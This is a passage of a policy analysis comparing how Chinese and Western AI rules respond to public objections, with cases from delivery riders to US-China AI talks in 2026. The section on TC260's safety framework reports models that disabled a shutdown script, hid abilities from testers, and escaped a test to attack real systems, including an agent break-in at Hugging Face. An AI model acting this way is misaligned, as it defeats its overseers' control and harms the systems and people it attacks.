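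This explains the absence of marches against AI in Beijing better than it explains the polls, because people in freer countries give similar answers. Nigeria and India hold competitive elections and have outspoken newspapers, and 74 per cent of respondents in Nigeria and 55 per cent in India thought AI's benefits were greater. The gap between rich countries and emerging economies remained after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for age and education. People who have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived may reasonably expect AI to help them too. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers 30 countries, excitement about AI also seems to correlate with people's economic outlook.

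Economic experience does not fully explain the difference, though. On average, half the respondents in emerging economies thought the benefits were greater, 15 points more than in the United States, and the share in China was another 19 points higher.

Greater use of AI may explain part of the remainder. In China 82 per cent said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI, compared with 65 per cent in rich countries. Qian cites a larger gap at work, where 88 per cent of Chinese respondents and 48 per cent of Americans said they used AI. People who use AI more also tend to trust it more, but trust may lead to use as well as result from it. Users do not trust AI for everything. One person Lai and colleagues interviewed at a Chinese high school was happy to use it for practical work but distrusted news written by it.

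Confidence in the rules may matter even more. Across all 47 countries, people who thought the safeguards were adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match). In China 49 per cent knew of a law or policy that applied to AI, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with less than 17 per cent in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. China does have specific rules for chatbots, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, so this answer reflects more than loyalty. *Beyond Risk Reduction* suggests that people who believe the state is protecting them may accept AI while remaining aware of its dangers, much as drivers with seat belts may take more risks.

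Americans, like people in China, trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, according to parallel surveys reported in Xiaojun Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2026). But the level of confidence differed in the Melbourne survey. At least half of Americans had little confidence that their government would develop and use AI in the public interest, whereas a clear majority in China had at least moderate confidence in theirs.

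This explanation is open to doubt because it relies on the answers that people have most reason to falsify. State control can also shape the answers people give sincerely. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Chinese people who followed the media more saw more benefits in AI, but not more risks. They suggest that state control of the media may be the reason. Someone who has read many reports of AI curing patients and few of it misidentifying suspects can answer sincerely, but might have answered differently if the press were freer.

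The polls are probably right that most people in China like AI more than most people in the West do. But they do not show that people consent to everything the state does with AI, because most of the questions were about AI in general, chatbots and medicine. An earlier study cited by Brauner and colleagues found that Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition more readily than Germans did. However, direct questions are least reliable on this subject, because the police are among the technology's main users. A list experiment on police cameras would reveal more about consent than another poll on optimism, but foreign organisations need official approval to conduct social surveys in China.

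## When people object, do the rules change?

Objections have changed AI rules in both China and Western countries. The best-documented Chinese changes all restrict companies rather than the police or ministries, and officials chose which complaints to act on. In Western countries, if an official refuses to act, objectors can turn to a court, a legislature or another level of government. But companies have also used these routes to block, weaken and delay rules.

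### How officials write a Chinese AI rule

Xi Jinping and other top leaders seldom decide the details of an AI rule. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) finds that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies' policy staff supply most of the ideas. The CAC then usually publishes a draft in its own name, collects comments, and issues the final version jointly with other ministries. It published its draft on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees next, on 27 August 2021. By 31 December, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator had also signed the regulation, which took effect in March 2022.

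The CAC first became concerned about algorithms because a popular news app, Toutiao, used one to pick its stories, which weakened the Party's control over what people read. As the idea of regulating algorithms moved through the bureaucracy, other people added their own concerns, including price discrimination and working conditions. Companies also persuaded officials to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis" in the next regulation, which covered faked media.

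Officials sometimes soften a draft after consultation. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that providers of generative AI guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which nobody can do for text gathered from the whole web. Chinese lawyers and companies criticised this, and the July version required only that providers take effective steps to improve the data. The criticism probably caused the change, but this is hard to prove because the comments were not published.

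### The delivery riders

The clearest case of a complaint that became a rule began on 8 September 2020, when People magazine published its investigation of food delivery riders. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled nearly the whole market. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights. The algorithms also sometimes sent riders the wrong way down a street. Chuang (2020), which translated the report, says the original link drew 3.16 million views on Weibo in about two months.

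The companies reacted within a day. Meituan gave riders eight more minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers offer to wait five minutes longer. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) linked these concessions directly to the article. Many readers thought Ele.me had passed the problem to its customers, and state television called for some oversight of the platforms.

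*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces the government's response to the complaint. In July 2021, the market regulator, the CAC and five other bodies told platforms to judge riders by a moderate algorithm with looser time limits instead of the "strictest algorithm". A month later, the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included a clause on adequate pay and rest for workers scheduled by an algorithm.

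Sheehan and Du rely on the order of events and on how closely the July document matched the article's complaints. They do not quote an official who credits the article, but the evidence is fairly strong, especially since a clause on riders' rest is unusual in a regulation about news feeds. Still, the government was already attacking the big technology companies that autumn for its own reasons. The same article might have achieved much less two years earlier, when officials were still promoting those companies.

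The rules had some effect. Both companies had to file descriptions of their algorithms with the CAC, and Meituan said it now shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times. An employee at one of them confirmed to the researchers that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority. But Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants?* found that riders still faced problems more than a year later, partly because companies treated them as independent contractors and so avoided the cost of labour protections.

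Police detained riders who tried to organise strikes, so they fared worse than the journalists. The government fixed part of the problem the riders complained about, but did not let them bargain over the rest.

### Guo Bing's face

Guo Bing's lawsuit had a weaker connection to later rules. Guo, a law lecturer, had bought a fingerprint-based annual pass to a Hangzhou wildlife park. The park then told him he could no longer enter without registering his face, and he sued in October 2019. In November 2020 a district court ordered the park to refund 1,038 yuan and delete his facial data, and in April 2021 a higher court ordered it to delete his fingerprints as well. Both courts treated the case mainly as a breach of contract and did not forbid compulsory face scans in general.

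National rules followed. In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges that shops and hotels violate customers' rights if they scan faces without proper consent, and that residents can demand another way into their building. In August the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which classifies facial data as sensitive. Since June 2025, a regulation from the CAC and the police ministry has barred companies from making a face scan the only way to prove identity when another method would work. This rule is close to what Guo wanted, but it came more than five years after he sued.

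Guo made the issue famous and plausibly influenced these texts, but the legislature had put the data law on its agenda in 2018, before he bought his pass. In March 2021 state television showed shops secretly scanning their customers, which may have influenced the court more than his case did. A wildlife park has to offer visitors an alternative to facial recognition. But the data law permits cameras in public places when public security requires them, so it does little to stop the screening of subway passengers that Lao Dongyan criticised in the same month that Guo sued.

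### Companions and dismissed workers

The rule on AI companions shows how much can change between a draft and a final text. The CAC published the draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. Concordia AI compared the two:

| Question | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which services? | All "human-like" AI | Only services offering "continuous emotional interaction", not tutoring or productivity tools |
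| A user talks of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The company must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Children | One "minor mode" | Modes for different ages; parental consent under 14; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |

Companies probably wanted the first two changes, since a service with millions of users would need a large staff to take over conversations. Concordia AI had predicted that officials would drop requirements that were hard to meet at that scale. Parents or child-protection officials may have asked for the stricter rules on children, but it is not clear who did.

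The pressure behind a similar law in California, SB 243, is easier to follow. Megan Garcia, who had sued the company Character.AI over her son's suicide, campaigned publicly for it. The governor signed it in October 2025, nine months after a state senator introduced it. Some children's groups withdrew their support because they thought late changes had made it too weak. The law also lets injured users sue companies, so families can help enforce it.

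Chinese employees have won protection through existing law. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes the Hangzhou man whose dismissal a court found illegal. He supervised quality control for a language model. After an upgrade, his employer argued that AI could do much of his work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused. In a similar case in Beijing, an employer called replacement by AI a "major change in objective circumstances", one of the grounds for dismissal in Chinese labour law. The arbitrators disagreed because the company had chosen to adopt AI.

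These decisions helped the two workers but created no new rule, since Chinese courts are not generally bound by one another's rulings. They may still change what employers do. Lawyers for Chinese companies say firms increasingly feel they have to consider retraining, a different job or extra compensation before dismissing someone. Some legal scholars want to go further and require companies to assess the effect on jobs before introducing a major AI system.

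### Three draft laws and no AI law

Legal scholars have had less success with a general AI law. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) and Nanjing University have each drafted one. The drafts differ on who should pay when AI causes harm. Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot on another company's model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Under the CUPL draft, a developer that knew or should have known about the misuse would be fully liable alongside the clinic. The CASS draft would require providers to prove that they were not at fault. Nanjing's draft would divide the cost according to each party's fault, control and contribution to the harm.

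The drafts also contain ideas that no ministry has adopted. Under the CASS draft, a company that retaliated against a whistleblower would owe at least 12 months' wages, and the protection covers reports of broad safety concerns as well as breaches of the law. The Nanjing draft, published in April 2026, would prohibit "large-scale unlawful surveillance" and has four articles limiting how the state may use AI. Surveillance that another law permits would remain legal. Still, the draft shows that scholars can propose limits on the government if they use the dry language of a model statute.

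China's government put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023. In October 2025 the legislature instead added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and Concordia AI points out that this article created no new duties for developers. Two pieces in state media in April 2026 argued that it was too early for a unified law, because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, but a law could still be years away.

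The scholars have a hopeful precedent. Zhang Xinbao, a law professor in Beijing, led an expert draft of the Personal Information Protection Law in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process. The law passed two years later and resembled his draft in some respects. But the legislature had already decided that it wanted a data law, and it has made no such commitment on AI. According to Geopolitechs, the government has also become much more cautious about AI legislation.

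### Loss of control in three official frameworks

Chinese scientists' warnings about loss of control have reached official guidance faster than the lawyers' proposals have become law. TC260 has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's direction. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, compares the first two. The last column comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

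| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people might lose control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | AI is already showing signs of improving itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control |
| Examples | A future possibility that "could not be ruled out" | A sharper version of the same scenario | Models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test into real systems |
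| Principle | None specifically on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same, with a promise to keep AI under human control at all times |

Version 3.0 does not name the companies in its examples, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It also describes agents that set out to complete a legitimate task and decide on their own to attack another computer system. A long appendix covers how to manage the risks of such agents.

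The scientists likely had some influence on this, but no public record connects a particular scientist to the text. They were warning of uncontrollable AI years before version 1.0, and the newsletter AI Safety in China noted how much attention that version gave to frontier risks. Chinese officials also often take ideas from academics, as Sheehan shows. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's notice of the release, lists the drafters as research institutes, companies and two bodies linked to the CAC. Concordia AI joined TC260's working group on AI safety in 2026, which gave it a seat in the committee but is not evidence that it wrote any of the framework.

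Recent incidents probably shaped version 3.0 more than another round of speeches would have, because version 3.0 cites them as evidence. Politics also mattered, since the promise about human control repeats almost exactly what Xi said in Shanghai two months earlier. A vice foreign minister had used similar words at the UN in September 2025.

The framework is advice rather than law, and it calls promoting innovation the first priority. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at CUPL, told state television in an interview that regulators could still use it to judge companies (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidance, telling developers of AI agents to make sure they can detect and block improper behaviour. Users are supposed to keep the final say over what an agent decides.

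By contrast, the CAC can punish companies that break its binding rules. In 2026 it sanctioned apps including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The framework itself sets no comparable penalty for developers that ignore its advice on loss of control.

### California's second attempt

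California's law on frontier AI is much better documented. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and have independent audits every year. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

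Objections changed the bill before the final vote. In August, partly in response to Anthropic, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to penalise a company before harm occurred. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that the bill covered models based on their size, although smaller models might be just as dangerous in some settings.

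After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies disclose more, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which cites the group's report in its opening findings. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

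Supporters of SB 1047 got a milder law, SB 53, which relies on companies' own safety plans and requires neither a complete shutdown mechanism nor outside audits. These milder terms probably made it acceptable to a governor who worried about driving the industry away.

### Companies and governments push back

The industry's allies in Washington responded to state laws like this one by trying to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, along with several Republican governors and child-safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban, then abandoned it, saying it would leave children and musicians exposed to exploitation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

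Here the objectors won within six weeks, largely because many of them held office. Supporters tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directed at state laws that obstruct federal AI policy, as the *AI Governance Handbook* notes. The order allowed the Justice Department to sue states and put some of their federal funding at risk, but a president cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

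Companies did better in Brussels. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in important parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. More than 100 advocacy groups objected but did not stop it. Mills reports that the revision, completed in July 2026, moved the deadlines for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The transparency rules took effect in August 2026 as planned.

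The companies asked for a delay and got most of it, but their request may not have been the only cause, because the Commission also had a practical reason. The technical standards that companies need to comply with the law were late, so keeping the old deadline might have forced them to guess what it required. The delay hurts people such as job applicants rejected by a biased program, who will have to wait 16 months longer for the new protections.

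On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates found the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic told reporters that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

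This is one of the few cases where objections certainly led to a change, because the company itself acknowledged the problem. But the change was to a proposal, not a rule, and critics could object only because someone had leaked the text. A bill drafted by a company gets no public consultation until a legislator introduces it.

Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 may eventually have larger effects. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. They relied on California's law against unfair business practices and quoted company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four days later, the state of California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which it called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Neither case has changed a rule so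 far. The nonprofits are asking for something extraordinary and may well lose.

### Speed and vetoes

The cases do not support a simple contrast between fast Chinese rules and slow Western ones.

| Case | From | To | Time | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery riders, China | Magazine report, September 2020 | Regulation in force, March 2022 | 18 months | The CAC and the ministries that signed |
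| AI companions, China | Draft, December 2025 | Rule in force, July 2026 | 7 months | The CAC and the agencies that signed |
| Compulsory face scans, China | Lawsuit, October 2019 | Regulation in force, June 2025 | 5 years and 8 months | The CAC and the police ministry |
| Frontier AI, California | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 23 months | Either house; the governor |
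| Ban on state AI laws, US | House vote, May 2025 | Senate removal, July 2025 | 6 weeks | Either house of Congress |
| Delay to the AI Act, EU | Companies' letter, July 2025 | Revision, July 2026 | 12 months | Parliament; member states |

The starting points differ, so small gaps in time mean little. The AI companion rule looks especially quick because the count begins with a finished draft. Still, the CAC can clearly move fast on a subject it cares about. The scholars' AI law, which needs agreement among many more officials, has made no progress. California took only five months longer to act than China did on the riders, despite a veto partway through.

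People can start a debate in both China and Western countries. In China, a journalist, a sociologist and a zoo pass holder have each done so. The places differ in what people can do next to change the rules. After Newsom's veto, Wiener could introduce another bill without Newsom's permission. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the CASS and CUPL drafts, can revise them and publish in *Science* with colleagues from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they cannot force a vote on the drafts. Wang makes a similar point about chatbots that foster emotional dependence, which Beijing can restrict quickly, but only in the way it chooses.

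Americans who object to a rule have more chances to change it than their Chinese counterparts, and their opponents have more chances to stop them. The Senate saved California's law but could have overridden it instead. A Chinese company that dislikes a rule can lobby the ministries, but it would be reckless to sue the CAC or finance a campaign against the officials who wrote it.

### Debates that changed nothing

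Being free to object does not guarantee that an objection will have any effect. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and none of the leading companies paused because of it. In September 2026, while Xi and Trump were preparing to meet, several heads of American AI companies called for slower development. Lee reports that the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but that "neither side agreed to slow anything down." Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

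Critics had asked for years for some kind of government review of new models before release, but Anthropic's Mythos model influenced the White House more than these appeals did. After Mythos, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review, according to a contributor to ChinaFile.

In China, the government adopted the national internet ID despite criticism, much of which censors had removed.

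### When the state uses the AI

Western objectors have also won against governments. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal records to flag people who might commit welfare fraud. Advocacy groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers had sued. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, after local campaigners persuaded the city's legislators.

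In Britain, an objector won a more limited victory. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, partly because the police had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policy and resumed scanning in 2022, and other British forces have since expanded their use of the technology. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition but allows it for several purposes, including searches for missing people and suspects in serious crimes. The Act does not cover national security.

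## How do the two debates affect each other?

Chinese and Western experts meet often, and governments have taken up a few of the ideas they discuss. But people on each side also cite the other in domestic debates, and this has probably affected policy more. Many Americans who oppose limits on AI say that China will not slow down, and many Chinese commentators treat American safety warnings as a way to hold China back. The events of 2026 partly support both claims.

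### Where the experts meet

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang began the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small private meetings that each end with a public statement. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September they called for emergency plans. The statement that Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed in Shanghai in 2025 came from the same series.

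The term "red lines" has since appeared in Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and DeepSeek's policy. The dialogues may have helped spread it, but Chinese officials had long used it for subjects from farmland to Taiwan, and Western companies and researchers use it too.

There is firmer evidence that the International AI Safety Report has influenced argument in China. In the report, about 100 experts led by Bengio summarise the research on AI risks for governments. Some 30 countries, including China, nominated members of the panel that advises them. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), an old and respected foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited the report to argue that managing AI risks had become a global problem.

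Track 2 talks, in which experts meet without officially representing their governments, attract less attention. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security, and discusses the fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons shared by the United States and China. These talks can maintain contact when governments stop talking, as the two governments did on AI safety between 2024 and 2026.

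The same few Chinese participants, whom officials already trust, attend most of these meetings. Critics of state surveillance, such as Lao Dongyan, do not attend regularly, so ideas about catastrophic risk pass between the two countries more easily than complaints about the police.

### Signing abroad, speaking at home

Few scientists in China have signed the best-known international warnings. At least two senior ones, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, alongside several hundred others. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the prominent early signatories. Signatories from China are hard to count exactly because people usually give their employer rather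 than their nationality, and the organisers kept adding names.

Signers differ in what they say at home. Zeng has kept warning about superintelligence, while Huang Tiejun supported a pause in 2023 but by 2025 was calling for stronger defences instead. Yao repeats his warnings in China, but neither he nor Ya-Qin Zhang seems to have campaigned in Chinese for the ban. The ban would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones, so campaigning for it would put them at odds with the government's policy of rapid development.

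### The May summit

Official talks between China and the United States had a poor record before 2026. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the idea of talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. It changed its mind when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking.

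The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 with different aims. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Carnegie says the meeting made no meaningful progress. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, however, credits the talks with an agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. There was no follow-up meeting for two years.

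When Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's announcement of the dialogue included no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called the agreement one of the visit's three most important results. He wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

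Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, where economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this a first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations. Including AI in the trade negotiations gave it a place in talks that both governments already cared about, but a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt work on AI accidents.

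### September 2026

By then the Chinese and American governments were already arguing about AI. In the second week of September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, that is, of training their models on the answers of more capable American models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

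On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and said a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. But he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wanted Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling, and crack down on remote access to data centres outside China.

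*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) describes the replies. On Sunday the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The same day Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said in answer to a question about the essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

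Guo's answer was hostile to Amodei, and many people took it as a refusal to slow down. But the remarks that Castillo and Chan quote leave open whether China would accept a slowdown on other terms. Trump was more explicit. He attacked efforts to restrain AI, and before the summit he wrote that he wanted no change. According to Lee, he also wrote that this was China's position.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The US and Chinese governments agreed to continue their AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials had also talked in New York about warning each other early of possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

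The channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think American spies were attacking and strike back. American officials could prevent this with a quick call explaining the accident, if they had noticed it and were willing to admit it, and if the Chinese believed them. Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

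### Two accounts of each deal

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts, which are nearly identical. But the two governments described the November meeting quite differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
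| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, November | Leaders agreed that humans must be involved | No such agreement in the state news agency's report |

The American and Chinese texts use different names because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese government's English text did not use it. An official who took "super intelligence" literally could argue that the American text did not cover an accident with an ordinary coding agent.

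Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. At the meeting, Xi called for better communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the wider gathering of Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

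Bessent announced the military agreement on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions from him, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not if a general had ordered the operation. Without a published text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version they agreed to, or whether China considers it an agreement.

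The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but by early December neither government seemed to have announced that it had taken place. On November 23 the Brookings Institution held a public discussion of how the two countries were moving forward. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Is it true that China will not slow down?

People in the United States use this claim to argue against restraint, because a country that stops alone might lose its lead without making the world safer. Companies also use a version of it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they said they would support a slowdown only if Chinese companies joined.

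Much of what China has said and done supports the claim. The government wants AI used throughout the economy by 2030, its own safety framework puts innovation first, and it has never publicly offered to slow down.

But nobody has properly tested whether China would agree to a slowdown. Trump rejected one himself, so Beijing never had to respond to an offer from the American government. The proposal it did receive came from a company and would have left the United States ahead, with China cut off from the chips it needed to catch up. Most governments would refuse such terms, so a refusal is weak evidence about whether China would accept equal limits. Beijing has already changed its mind once about holding talks, although a slowdown would require it to give up far more than talks do.

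The claim is also irrelevant to many safety measures. A company can report accidents, protect whistleblowers or let outsiders test its models without giving up much of its lead. An American who opposes a whistleblower law because of China would need to show that preventing engineers from reporting problems helps the United States compete. China already requires approval before companies launch public chatbots, and DeepSeek now has a procedure for withholding a dangerous model's weights.

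Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes a more careful argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls, because he thinks only pressure will change Beijing's calculations. The record does not show whether he is right. China agreed to talk in 2024 and again in 2026 while American controls were in place, so the controls at least did not prevent talks. But the Geneva meeting went badly because China's delegates wanted to discuss those controls.

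### Are American warnings a way to hold China back?

Global Times was right about part of Amodei's essay, which did ask for measures to keep China behind. He also told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Some Americans object to this too. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it.

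The essay also fitted a pattern of Anthropic supporting limits on China's access to chips. On 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Anthropic published a report that defended chip controls and warned that Chinese laboratories might narrow the American lead to a few months by exploiting loopholes. Fudan University's CGAIG discussed the report together with a bill in Congress to restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. In November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips, as Amodei had asked two months earlier. His essay may have had no influence on the decision, since the government was also reacting to a spying scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. But a Chinese reader could reasonably notice that Amodei had called for the same trade restriction in an essay about safety.

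The accusation is wrong if it means that Americans invented the danger. Trump is more open than almost anyone about wanting to beat China, yet he rejected the warnings. Chinese institutions also repeat the warnings to Chinese readers, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the risk was American propaganda. TC260's latest framework warns developers that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and CICIR cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of rapidly growing risk.

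Someone can believe AI is dangerous and still want China to stay behind, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without being overtaken. But to Beijing, a lead that Americans want for safety looks the same as one they want for power. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation that studies Asia, asked in Castillo and Chan's report: if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

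One proposal is a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States eases its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. It would be hard to enforce. China could keep the chips after abandoning its commitments, and Chinese negotiators would worry that Congress might restore the controls at any time. In a November interview, Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement and called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

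Suspicion in each country increases suspicion in the other. Americans cite China's hostile replies as a reason for more controls, and Chinese commentators cite the controls as a reason to distrust the next safety proposal. People who want an agreement use evidence from abroad to make their case at home. MIRI collects quotations from worried Chinese scientists to persuade Americans that China might cooperate, while CICIR uses an international report and an American model to persuade Chinese readers that the danger is real.

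### Whose view does a Chinese expert express?

Foreigners looking for signs of Beijing's intentions often read Chinese academics closely. AI Safety in China translated parts of several articles published within four days around the May summit and warned that the articles were not official policy.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's CISS, called a broad framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She wanted the two countries to work on narrow problems, for example by comparing safety tests, agreeing on terms and rehearsing emergencies. She also warned that one side might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to add detailed rules to the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons and extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

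Cai Cuihong, deputy director of CGAIG, put more emphasis on conditions. She said China would share information about incidents and testing methods only if the United States did the same, and would not accept being "folded passively" into American rules. She also warned against using AI safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange, and insisted that developing countries take part.

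| Expert | A proposal in May | Closest official result by November |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian | A way to communicate about AI incidents | A channel, agreed in September |
| Xiao Qian | Joint or parallel emergency exercises | None announced |
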